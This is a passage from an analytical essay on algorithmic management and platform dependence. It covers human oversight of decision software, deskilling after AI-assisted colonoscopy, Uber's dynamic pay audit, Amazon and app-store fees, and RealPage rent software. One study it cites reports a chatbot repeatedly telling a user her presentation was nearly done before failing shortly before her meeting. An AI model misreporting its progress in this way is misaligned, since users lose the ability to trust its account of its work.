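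In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. For a time the software miscalculated some of the scores, which gave researchers a way to distinguish sensible agreement from automatic approval. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could check the score against other records about the family. A manager who sees only a picker's score of 92.5, and doesn't know about the broken conveyor, has nothing to check it against.

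Managers don't always improve decisions by overruling a system. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow candidate ahead of a green one. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired before. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests that many exceptions reflected bias or mistakes rather than inside knowledge of the applicants.

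This gives employers a good reason to restrict managers' discretion. Suppose a firm hires 1,000 people a year, and managers' exceptions cause 50 extra early departures among them. If each replacement costs £2,000, removing that discretion would save £100,000. It would also remove the people most likely to notice if the test began to fail, for example because the job had changed. Software could gain authority this way without anyone trusting it blindly, but the firm would have chosen this and could reverse it.

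Many organisations nevertheless rely on human review to make these systems safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty software, because an agency can point to a reviewer and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they depend on it. The Allegheny study shows that people can sometimes provide effective oversight, so the evidence would have to concern the particular task and the time staff have for it. Nearly 90 per cent of the managers the OECD surveyed said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaint channel, but the OECD says more research is needed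 on whether these measures work.

Mistakes may also reduce reliance less than one would expect. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and was repeatedly told it was nearly done. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that it had made her more capable overall. Among people who felt this way, errors didn't significantly change how much they used chatbots. But the study, several of whose authors work at Google, recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped because of errors. The participants had also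 chosen the tool themselves. A warehouse picker doesn't choose her scanner, and the manager who would have to deal with its errors may not be the person who bought it.

### Whether the skill to take over fades

An organisation can take decisions back from a system only if its staff can still make them. Among managers surveyed by the OECD, 60 per cent said the new tools had increased the need for analytical skills, and 32 per cent said the same of social skills. But managers don't necessarily practise the skills they need, and one who is good at reading a dashboard may never have built a rota.

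The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from hospitals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After its introduction, doctors used the AI in some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

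The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. If the AI caused it, a skill built up over years weakened within months. The drop was unlikely to be due to chance alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

However, the study had no comparison group of centres that never received AI. The patients, the workload or the doctors' schedules might have changed at the same time, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse with practice. Doctors may have kept their ability but paid less attention when they knew the AI was off, which would be easier to fix.

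Scheduling a warehouse also depends more on knowing particular people and places than spotting a growth on a screen does. The finding makes the skill-loss step of the accumulation argument more plausible than theory alone did, but nobody has shown the same decline in managers who stopped making their own rotas or judging their own staff.

### When organisations take decisions back

Several organisations have withdrawn or narrowed systems of this kind. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that rated applicants from one to five stars. As Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018, the company had trained the tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers removed that effect but couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Recruiters had looked at the ratings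 but hadn't relied on them alone, so the company still had people who could assess applicants.

In early 2020, Barclays tested software at its London headquarters that tracked how long employees spent at their desks and prompted those who took long breaks. After staff complained and the press covered the story, the bank stopped showing managers data on individuals. The software had not failed, but employees objected to being monitored this way, and the bank decided that continuing to give managers the data wasn't worth the trouble.

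Starbucks kept its scheduling software and changed the rules for using it. In 2014 Jodi Kantor described in the New York Times how the software gave a barista and single mother shifts that changed from week to week, sometimes with only a few days' notice. The company promptly promised to post schedules at least a week ahead and to stop making people close a shop at night and open it the next morning. A year later the same newspaper reported that many shops were falling short of these promises. Software can follow a rule about rest between shifts as easily as one about cost, so staffing budgets and managers' incentives probably slowed progress more than any difficulty in changing the program.

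Poland abolished its profiling of unemployed people in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis. This case matters most for the accumulation view because staff had almost never overruled the software. By that measure, the software had as much real authority as any system described here, yet the state was able to remove it after five years. How rarely staff object to a system's decisions may therefore be a poor guide to whether their organisation or a court can end its use.

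These reversals had different causes: a defect that the owner found, objections from staff, bad publicity and a court ruling. None of the owners wanted to stop using a system and found that they couldn't. But two of the systems were still on trial, and a firm that had tried and failed to withdraw an older one would have little reason to say so. Refusing a system is also easier than removing it. In every country the OECD surveyed except the United States, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers at firms without algorithmic management gave for not using it. Those employees could object while the firm still had people doing the work by hand.

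## Whether drivers' pay and terms worsened under algorithmic dispatch and pricing

Uber has used software to assign drivers' trips from the start, but it changed how the software set their pay. Because the app records every trip and payment, ride-hailing offers a better test than a warehouse of whether people get worse terms from a coordination system over time.

### From a fixed commission to two separate prices

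Under Uber's old UK system, passengers paid a fare based on time and distance, and drivers received it minus a fixed commission. At 25 per cent, a driver earned £15 from a £20 fare and £21 from a £28 fare, so drivers gained whenever passengers paid more. Dynamic pricing, which Uber announced in London in February 2023, lets the fare and the driver's pay vary independently. According to Binns and colleagues, the app bases both on the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either person will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. A driver could still earn £21 from a £28 fare, but could also earn £14, or even £30, which would leave Uber with a £2 loss.

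Uber's weekly earnings reports used to show drivers what passengers had paid. Uber removed the fares after it introduced dynamic pricing, and later added the average share it kept each week, which doesn't show Uber's share of each fare. If Uber keeps 10 per cent of one trip and 40 per cent of the next, the driver sees an average of 25 per cent and can't tell which trip was the worse deal.

Dynamic pay also makes collective bargaining harder. Drivers could once have demanded a cut in commission from, for example, 25 to 20 per cent. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues in *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026) that unions no longer have a wage rate to negotiate over. They could still ask for a minimum payment per mile or a cap on the platform's share of fares, but they couldn't enforce the cap without knowing what passengers paid.

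### What the audit found

Binns and colleagues got the fares through data protection law, which entitles people in the UK to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the data for 258 UK drivers who volunteered. Uber's responses covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical response contained at least 40 files, and no number linked a fare to the driver's payment for the same trip, so the researchers matched the two by timestamp. To see how pay changed, they compared the year before February 2023 with the year after.

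| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average pay per hour driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Average hourly pay of the 114 drivers with records for both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's share of the fare (mean) | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare (median) | 25% | 29% |

None of the pay figures deducts fuel, insurance or maintenance. If those costs came to £8 for each hour logged in, the fall from £22.20 to £19.06, which is 14 per cent before costs, would be 22 per cent after them.

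After adjustment for inflation, pay per hour logged in fell by 14 per cent, but pay per hour of driving fell by only 3 per cent, because drivers spent more of their logged-in time waiting. Judging from the pay figures, they were driving for about 36 minutes of each logged-in hour in the "before" period and about 32 in the "after" period. If those four minutes had been the only change, average pay would have dropped to about £19.64 per hour logged in, so extra waiting accounts for roughly four-fifths of the loss. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

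Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting, although the Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that waiting counts as working time. Extra drivers therefore cost the company very little and help passengers get a car quickly, but they leave each driver with fewer trips. Drivers told the researchers that a wave of new recruits had reduced their trips in this way. If they are right, most of the fall in hourly pay came from the number of drivers Uber signed up, and less from the pricing algorithm. In Nash's terms, the recruits raised Uber's disagreement point, which is the payoff it gets if bargaining fails.

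### Why the take rate was both 25 and 29 per cent

Uber says its share of fares has stayed stable, while the university's press release, *Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), reports that it rose from around 25 to 29 per cent. Both statements fit the audit because the 29 per cent is a median, which the press release doesn't mention. If Uber kept 13, 24, 29, 29 and 30 per cent of five drivers' fares, the mean would be 25 per cent but the median would be 29. In the audit, only 46 per cent of drivers still kept an average of 75 per cent or more of the fare, and Uber took over half of the fare on some trips.

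The hourly figures don't produce the same 29 per cent. The audit estimates that Uber received £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips, after paying the driver. Comparing this with the £19.06 would suggest that Uber kept 38 per cent, but only the £19.06 includes waiting time. Using £35.91 instead gives about 25 per cent, close to the mean, although the two hourly figures don't cover exactly the same dates.

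Uber received £11.70 an hour, 38 per cent more than the £8.47 it received between January 2020 and February 2022. Binns and colleagues attribute the rise to Uber taking a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. For example, if Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25 per cent, but it receives £17 of the £50 total, or 34 per cent.

The 38 per cent rise can't all be attributed to dynamic pricing, because two other causes probably contributed. Uber's commission rose from 20 to 25 per cent partway through the earlier period, which by itself would increase its income from the same fares by a quarter. The paper also doesn't say that it adjusted the two figures behind the 38 per cent rise for inflation, which was high in the years between.

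### Winners, losers and lost knowledge

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. A gap then opened between them, and it narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. The paper says these drivers' pay fell by more than the average for the whole sample, but the printed figures show a smaller fall, of 8 per cent. It doesn't say whether the £18.52 is adjusted for inflation. If it isn't, and prices rose by 8 per cent, the real fall would be about 15 per cent and the paper's statement would be correct.

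Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict a trip's pay from experience. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year. They scored each model by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

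Other results in the paper weaken the case that this was a complete collapse. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay under the new system followed patterns that drivers might learn in time. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless. Uber changed some of its data fields in 2022, which may have affected the models trained on that year. A driver has far less to learn from than a model with more than 60 facts about each of thousands of trips.

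### What else could explain the fall

The volunteers were a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and they had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against the company. They were similar to drivers generally in age and sex. The comparison over time would still be fair if they had earned less than other drivers throughout, but it would be misleading if they volunteered because their pay had recently dropped, which is a plausible reason to share records with a campaign. The paper notes that drivers who joined Uber after the change earned more than established ones, so the experience of long-serving drivers may not be typical.

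The date of the change is too unclear for a reliable before-and-after comparison. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates upfront pricing to 2020 and variable UK commissions to 2022. This can't be checked against the audit's data, which contain no usable fares from February 2022 to February 2023. If commissions did vary in 2022, part of the audit's "before" year already fell under the new system, and the comparison could understate that system's effect.

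Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may also have changed, and Binns and colleagues accept that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. Their data are good evidence that most of these drivers earned less per hour after dynamic pricing was introduced, but weaker evidence that the algorithm was the reason. There is little doubt that dynamic pricing led to the variable take rate, because Uber couldn't have charged it under a fixed commission.

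### Uber's reply and the claimants' figures

Uber said it did not recognise the audit's figures. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier. But total earnings can rise while each driver earns less, if the number of drivers grows. If 100,000 drivers earned £10,000 each in one year and 110,000 earned £9,500 each in the next, the total would rise from £1 billion to £1.045 billion. Uber could settle the question by publishing drivers' average pay for each hour they are logged in.

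The disagreement about the take rate is partly about accounting. When Uber calculates the weekly average that drivers see, it subtracts passengers' discounts from its share, but the audit doesn't. If a trip's full fare is £20, the passenger has a £4 discount and the driver gets £14, the audit counts £6 as Uber's share and Uber counts £2. Uber's method is closer to the money it receives, while the audit's is closer to how the company values the trip.

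The claimants in a new lawsuit allege larger losses. In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries, with a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Oxera. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that Oxera found dynamic pay had reduced affected UK drivers' incomes by an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and their real hourly pay by £3.44.

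The UK estimate covers only "affected" drivers, who make up 66.7 per cent of UK drivers according to ECO's *Motoristas movem ação contra a Uber por violação de dados e remunerações* (2026). If the other third lost nothing, the average loss across all drivers would be about £3,560 a year, and it would be lower if some of them gained. In the Netherlands, Oxera found losses for 48 per cent of drivers. The claimants have an interest in a high estimate, as does Innsworth, the investor funding the case according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber’s algorithmic pay systems*. Uber rejected the allegations before it had seen the claim, and no court has yet tested Oxera's method.

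American evidence also suggests that pay fell, but it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect either. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) analysed trip records published by the city of Chicago, so its data doesn't depend on which drivers volunteer to take part. Drivers' earnings surged in early 2021 and then fluctuated, while their inflation-adjusted income declined. Any comparison that starts at the peak will exaggerate the fall.

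Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) combined interviews with a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, and put their median pay at $5.12 an hour, including tips, after costs. The report covers seven companies, among them Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. Sathuluri's *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis* (2026) summarises the report's charge that the companies use algorithms to extract labour while avoiding an employer's legal obligations. The survey is evidence of very low pay, but it was taken only once, so it can't show whether pay used to be higher.

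### Whether the app pays each driver as little as it can

A more serious accusation is that Uber learns how little each driver will accept. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls the wider practice algorithmic wage discrimination. *The House Always Wins*, her short essay for the LPE Project, describes people with the same skill who do the same work for the same company at the same time but earn different hourly pay. The firm calculates that pay from data about demand, location and the worker's own behaviour. Pixel Envy's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy* quotes her as writing that the firm may pay as little as its system predicts the worker will accept.

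Paying each driver the least they are predicted to accept would affect bargaining power even if no one's pay fell below a legal minimum. Suppose one driver would do a trip for £6 and another would do it for £10. A platform that must offer both the same rate has to offer £10 to be sure that whichever driver it asks will accept. If it can predict each driver's limit, it can pay the first driver £6 and keep the £4 difference. Each driver then gets only just enough to make the trip worth accepting, so a driver with few alternatives is paid less.

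Drivers have seen different offers for what appears to be the same job. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and found nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. According to The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск*, a London driver, Kola Oba, was offered £23 for a trip, while a colleague was offered £27 for the same one. Oba thinks he was offered less because he had often accepted low-paying trips. Uber attributes such gaps to GPS data, dynamic pricing, promotions and testing, and denies that a driver's history affects them.

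In a call with investors that Binns and colleagues quote, Uber's chief executive described targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and "behavioral patterns", with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This is strong evidence that Uber personalises which trips a driver sees. It is weaker evidence for the accusation that Uber pays two drivers differently for the same trip because of their past behaviour, since the targeting could just mean that a driver who likes airport runs sees more of them.

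In the audit, drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered than drivers whose pay fell. We would expect the opposite if Oba's theory were right and the app cut the pay of drivers who accept readily. But drivers who get better offers also have more reason to accept them, so the comparison doesn't rule the theory out.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign some drivers to accept almost every trip for a month and others to refuse cheap ones. Pairs of drivers, one from each group, would then wait in the same place and record their offers for the same trips. If acceptance history made no difference, the choosier driver would get the better offer in about 100 of 200 cases where the offers differed. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 150. A court could get a more direct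 answer by ordering Uber to run its pricing model twice on one trip, changing only the driver's history.

Drivers can rarely produce such evidence themselves. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille, said in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* (2026) that the company refused his requests for his own data or met them only in part. Even a driver's complete data would not show what the app had offered other drivers.

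### What flexibility is worth

Many drivers stay despite lower pay, partly because they can choose their hours. The best-known estimate of the value of this flexibility predates the change in London. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen, 2019) used the hourly earnings of American Uber drivers to infer the lowest pay each would accept at different times. It estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from working for Uber as they would have from a less flexible arrangement.

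Average wages don't measure what drivers gain from choosing their hours. A driver might be willing to work for £8 an hour on Tuesday morning but want £30 an hour on Saturday evening. If the app pays £15 an hour at both times, she works for an hour on Tuesday and is £7 better off. She would turn down a job that required both hours at the same rate, because it would pay her £30 for time she values at £38.

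But a driver who values flexibility will also accept a larger pay cut before leaving. If choosing her hours is worth £4 an hour to her, a platform could pay nearly £4 an hour less than an otherwise similar job with fixed shifts and still keep her. Her decision to stay shows that Uber is better than her alternatives, but her terms could still have worsened. Uber's argument that drivers choose the app can therefore sound stronger than it is.

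Drivers' freedom to choose their hours also depends on when the work pays enough. Uber says drivers can accept or refuse any trip and see the destination and pay first. Mehmet, a London driver whose account appears in the TUC report, says he has about six seconds to decide and works early mornings and early evenings because he wouldn't earn enough at other times. Worker Info Exchange supplied some of the report's material, so his account isn't independent of the campaign. A taxi driver with a fixed tariff would also have to work when demand was high, but could estimate beforehand how much a busy hour was likely to earn them.

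### Cars without drivers

Drivers still have some leverage because someone has to drive the car, but Uber plans to offer driverless cars in European cities, according to *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026). Driverless cars can't explain the fall in pay that the audit found, because its data end in 2024, before any UK passenger could hail one. The effect on earnings should appear first in American cities such as Austin and Atlanta, where Uber has offered driverless cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, since 2025. A fair test would compare drivers' pay per hour logged in there with pay in similar cities without driverless cars, before and after the cars arrived. Drivers' total earnings would be a poor measure, since they could fall simply because some drivers had left.

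Driverless cars would probably take a larger share of human drivers' trips in quiet hours than in busy ones. If a city has 1,000 ride requests in its busiest hour and 400 in a quiet one, and 300 driverless cars each take one trip an hour, human drivers keep 700 trips in the busiest hour but only 100 in the quiet one. The owner of a driverless car has already bought it and pays no wages while it waits, so has little reason to park it when demand is low. People who drive full time would lose a much larger share of their work than people who drive only on Friday nights.

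The driverless cars would also make a strike less damaging. A complete walkout at the busiest hour would stop 700 trips instead of all 1,000. That is still a serious threat, so drivers could keep considerable leverage at peak times as long as the driverless fleet is too small to meet peak demand. If many drivers left because the quiet hours no longer paid enough, those who remained might even be able to demand more at the peak.

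Driverless cars could weaken Uber's own bargaining position. If one company owned 300 of them, it could withdraw them all on the same day or offer them through its own app, so Uber would have to negotiate with it in a way it has never had to with a driver.

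## Whether platforms tighten their terms once businesses depend on them

Many businesses, like drivers, earn their living through somebody else's software. They reach most of their customers through a marketplace, an app store or a booking system, whose operator can change the fees and rules after they come to rely on it. Price lists, court filings and sellers' accounts record such changes over decades, so platforms offer a longer test of whether terms worsen as dependence grows.

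### What makes leaving expensive

Sellers join a marketplace because buyers use it, and buyers come because sellers are there. This is a network effect, like the one that drew banks to SWIFT. A seller who leaves also faces switching costs. She loses her reviews, pays to move her stock out of the platform's warehouse and has to learn how another site ranks products.

Suppose a business owner earns 100 a year on a platform after fees. Elsewhere she would earn 70, and moving would cost her 15. If she left, she would end the first year with 55, so she is locked in unless her fees rise by more than 45. If she plans three years ahead, the cost of moving comes to 5 a year, and the largest fee rise she would accept falls to 35 a year.

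Selling on several platforms lowers the limit further. If she already has listings and reviews on a rival site, moving the rest of her business there might cost 3 instead of 15, and she might earn 85 there instead of 70. She would then leave over any rise above 18 in a single year. The platform could raise the limit again by making it harder for her to sell elsewhere. If it demoted sellers who charged less on other sites, for example, she couldn't attract buyers to the rival site with lower prices. If that cut her earnings there from 85 to 75, her limit would rise to 28.

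Even a platform with locked-in sellers may not charge the maximum, because some sellers can leave more easily than others. If the largest fee rises that sellers would accept were spread evenly between 0 and 45, a rise of 45 would drive nearly all of them away. The most profitable rise would be 22.5, or less if the platform already collected fees that it would lose when sellers left.

Sellers who pay higher fees can also end up better off than before, if the platform brings them enough new buyers.

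### Amazon's share of each sale

Amazon charges independent sellers a commission, sells them advertising and, if they want it, stores and delivers their goods. Three estimates of what sellers pay in total differ in level, but all show a steep rise. In a lawsuit accusing Amazon of monopoly, the US competition regulator (FTC, 2023) gives figures for sellers who use Amazon's delivery service. ILSR, a campaign group that opposes Amazon's dominance, estimates the share that Amazon takes from sellers in the United States. Fortune (2025) reports figures for 2016 and 2022 from the research firm Marketplace Pulse, which based them on the accounts of a sample of sellers.

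| Estimate | Sellers counted | Earliest share of sales | Latest share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Those who use Amazon's delivery | 27.6% in 2014 | Nearly 50% in 2022 |
| ILSR | Independent sellers in the US | 19% in 2014 | 45% in the first half of 2023 |
| Marketplace Pulse | A sample | About 33% in 2016 | Over 50% in 2022 |

Some of the rise in ILSR's figure may reflect sellers buying more services from Amazon. Suppose sellers who post their own parcels pay Amazon 15 per cent of their sales and those who use its delivery service pay 30. If the service's share of sales grew from 30 to 80 per cent, the average would rise from 19.5 to 27 per cent without any change in Amazon's prices, and the sellers who switched would save what they used to spend on postage. The FTC's comparison avoids this problem because it covers only sellers who use the service, and the share of sales they pay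 Amazon still almost doubled.

The commission hardly contributed to the increase, since the typical rate has been 15 per cent for over a decade, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue*. ILSR estimates that advertising raised the cost of listing and selling a product from 15 to 22 per cent of the price in six years. That leaves about 23 of the 45 per cent total for storage and delivery. On a $40 item, that is $6 in commission, $2.80 in advertising and $9.20 in storage and delivery. Similarly in Europe, SOMO (2023), a Dutch research organisation, found that Amazon had raised its delivery and storage prices since 2017, while its European advertising revenue had grown nearly 17-fold.

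Amazon replies that sellers get a good service for their money. Mehta (2025), its vice-president for seller services, wrote in *Update to U.S. Referral and Fulfillment by Amazon fees for 2026* that American commission and delivery fees didn't rise in 2025 and would rise by an average of only 8 cents per item in 2026. Other large carriers had raised their prices by 3.9 to 5.9 per cent a year. Marketplace Pulse accepts part of this defence, because sellers would have to pay for warehouses and advertising elsewhere too, and outside warehouses aren't always cheaper. But Mehta's figures leave out advertising, which sellers increasingly can't avoid. The FTC alleges that shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on an advertised product than on an unadvertised one.

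Amazon sets the rules of its advertising auctions and collects the money from them. On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued it over those rules. Amazon had described the auctions as "second price", meaning the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. If one seller bids $2 a click and her closest rival bids $1.20 for an equally relevant advert, she should pay $1.21. The FTC says that Amazon added an undisclosed "soft reserve price" in 2019. A soft reserve of $1.80 would raise her price to $1.80, and one of $2.50 would make her pay her full $2 bid. The agency alleges that winners of the main type of advert paid their full bid 30 to 40 per cent of the time in 2021 and about 80 per cent of the time in 2024.

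Amazon doesn't dispute using soft reserves but denies that they harmed anyone, according to Search Engine Journal's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Alleged $20 Billion Advertising Surcharge Scheme*. It says the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 and that clicks became more likely to lead to a sale. Flat prices don't show whether clicks would have been cheaper without soft reserves. Amazon also says average winning bids fell by half between 2019 and 2025. If advertisers bid less because they had noticed what they were paying, that would have limited the damage.

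### Why sellers stay, and what they can still threaten

Sellers' behaviour fits the lock-in calculation. Marketplace Pulse's *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers* (2026), which surveyed only 181 merchants, found that 24 per cent of the sellers most frustrated with fees were reducing Amazon's share of their revenue, while 42 per cent were increasing it. It also found that profit margins had fallen over the year for 47 per cent of sellers, though American tariffs were raising many sellers' costs at the time.

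Amazon may also have made selling elsewhere less attractive. The FTC alleges that Amazon's software searches the web for lower prices and removes the offers of sellers who charge less elsewhere from the "Buy Box", the button most shoppers use. One seller said Amazon's fees would make it lose $1.70 on every item if it matched its lower outside price on Amazon. ILSR reports that Amazon charged $3.77 to deliver a 13-ounce item bought on its own site and $8.25 for the same item bought elsewhere. No court has ruled on the FTC's monopoly claims, and *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the trial is set for 2027.

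Amazon also depends on its sellers. Independent sellers account for 62 per cent of the units sold on Amazon, and Marketplace Pulse estimates that fewer than 8,000 of them make half of the independent sales in the United States, down from 15,000 less than three years earlier. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) reports that Amazon disputes these estimates. If they are right, a few thousand large sellers could threaten Amazon much more effectively than half a million small ones. In April 2026 some sellers planned a one-day advertising boycott after Amazon decided to deduct advertising costs directly from their earnings. The day before the boycott, Amazon postponed the change until August. Marketplace Pulse calculated that a boycott by even 1,000 large sellers would have cost Amazon only about $3 million, less than 2 per cent of a day's advertising revenue, and thought that the pending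 monopoly case and sellers' mood mattered more.

If the FTC's allegations are accurate, authority passed from sellers to Amazon, and they give no sign that it passed to the ranking software. The complaint describes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, telling executives to "accept more defects", meaning irrelevant adverts, to sell more advertising. When staff at Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, wanted its products treated better than rivals' in a panel of expert recommendations, the head of search objected but was overruled. In both cases, managers decided what the software should favour.

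### App-store commissions and the power behind them

Apple has made its App Store rules stricter but has not raised its standard commission, which was 30 per cent when the store opened in 2008. It later introduced a 15 per cent rate for small developers and for subscriptions after their first year. In 2011 Apple required apps that sold digital content to offer its own payment system and barred them from linking to outside shops. Publishers who had sold through their own websites then had to pay the commission or remove the link.

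Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, challenged those rules in 2020 by adding its own payment option to the game. Apple removed the game from the store, and Epic sued. Apple won most of the case in 2021, but the judge ordered it to let developers link to outside payment. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27 per cent commission on purchases made within seven days of a click. On a $10 purchase, a developer would save 30 cents in commission and might spend all of it on card processing. Few developers added links, according to MacRumors' *Epic Games Wins Reversal of Stay in App Store Fee Legal Battle* (2026).

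In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated her order and barred it from charging for these links at all. An appeals court upheld that finding in December but said Apple should have a chance to argue for some fee. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal. The justices will consider whether Apple was in contempt, not whether it runs an illegal monopoly, according to Thubron's *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court* (2026). Apple has meanwhile offered to charge 15 per cent, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. The links were still free of commission in mid-November. Argument is set for 11 January, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

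European law attacks the rules themselves. The Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Apple since March 2024, requires large "gatekeeper" platforms to let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting this. After long negotiations, Apple (2026) introduced new European terms from 1 October 2026:

| How the customer buys | Standard commission | Reduced rate for small developers and some others |
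|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| Another payment system inside the app | 20% | 10% |
| A link to a website | 15% | 10% |
| Any digital purchase in an app from outside the App Store | 5% | – |

On a €10 purchase, a large developer now pays Apple €2.60 instead of €3, or €1.50 if the customer follows a link. Apple still has power over apps distributed outside its store. Epic will owe Apple 5 per cent of digital purchases made through Epic's own app store on European iPhones. Apple also decides which companies may distribute apps outside its store, inspects every such app and requires developers to keep their chosen payment options for 12 months. It says its commissions pay for security, privacy and app review.

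Asianet Newsable's *Apple Overhauls EU App Store Policies to Settle Long-Standing Antitrust Dispute* reports that the Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor them. Epic called them "junk fees" and argued that the law entitles developers to link out for free, according to Astera's *ЕС одобрил изменения App Store, Epic Games назвала новые сборы Apple «мусорными»*. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, quotes a commenter who objects that developers still can't reach iPhone users without a contract with Apple. European developers now have better prices, but Apple still drafts the terms and the Commission reacts to them.

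Google also charged 30 per cent, although Android had always allowed other app stores. Epic sued Google on the same day in 2020 as it sued Apple, and in 2023 a jury found that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly, partly through deals that discouraged phone makers and developers from using rival stores. Developers could in principle avoid Google's store, but its private deals kept most of them from doing so. A judge ordered Google to let developers direct customers to outside payment and to distribute rival stores through its own. Google lost its appeal, and American developers gained the right to link to outside payment in October 2025. The following month Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would cap Google's commission at 9 or 20 per cent, depending on the purchase.

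### When the platform serves only one side

Marketplaces can impose harsher terms on the businesses that use them. RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, could instead help its users charge tenants more. Tenants don't choose the software and often don't know it exists.

The problem is easiest to see with two landlords who each own 100 similar flats. Suppose each would fill 95 flats if both charged $1,500 a month. If both charged $1,600, each would fill 92. If only one charged $1,600, it would fill 85 and the cheaper landlord would fill 99. A landlord's monthly income would then be:

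| This landlord charges | The other charges $1,500 | The other charges $1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $142,500 | $148,500 |
| $1,600 | $136,000 | $147,200 |

Both landlords do better at $1,600 than at $1,500, but each can gain by undercutting the other, so competition brings the rent back to $1,500. Software that advises both could keep the rent at $1,600 by learning from their private leases, recommending $1,600 to each and discouraging them from cutting the rent to fill empty flats. The landlords would not have to trust or even speak to each other. In 2024 the US Justice Department accused RealPage of helping landlords coordinate in this way. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that the software also recommended lower rents when demand was weak.

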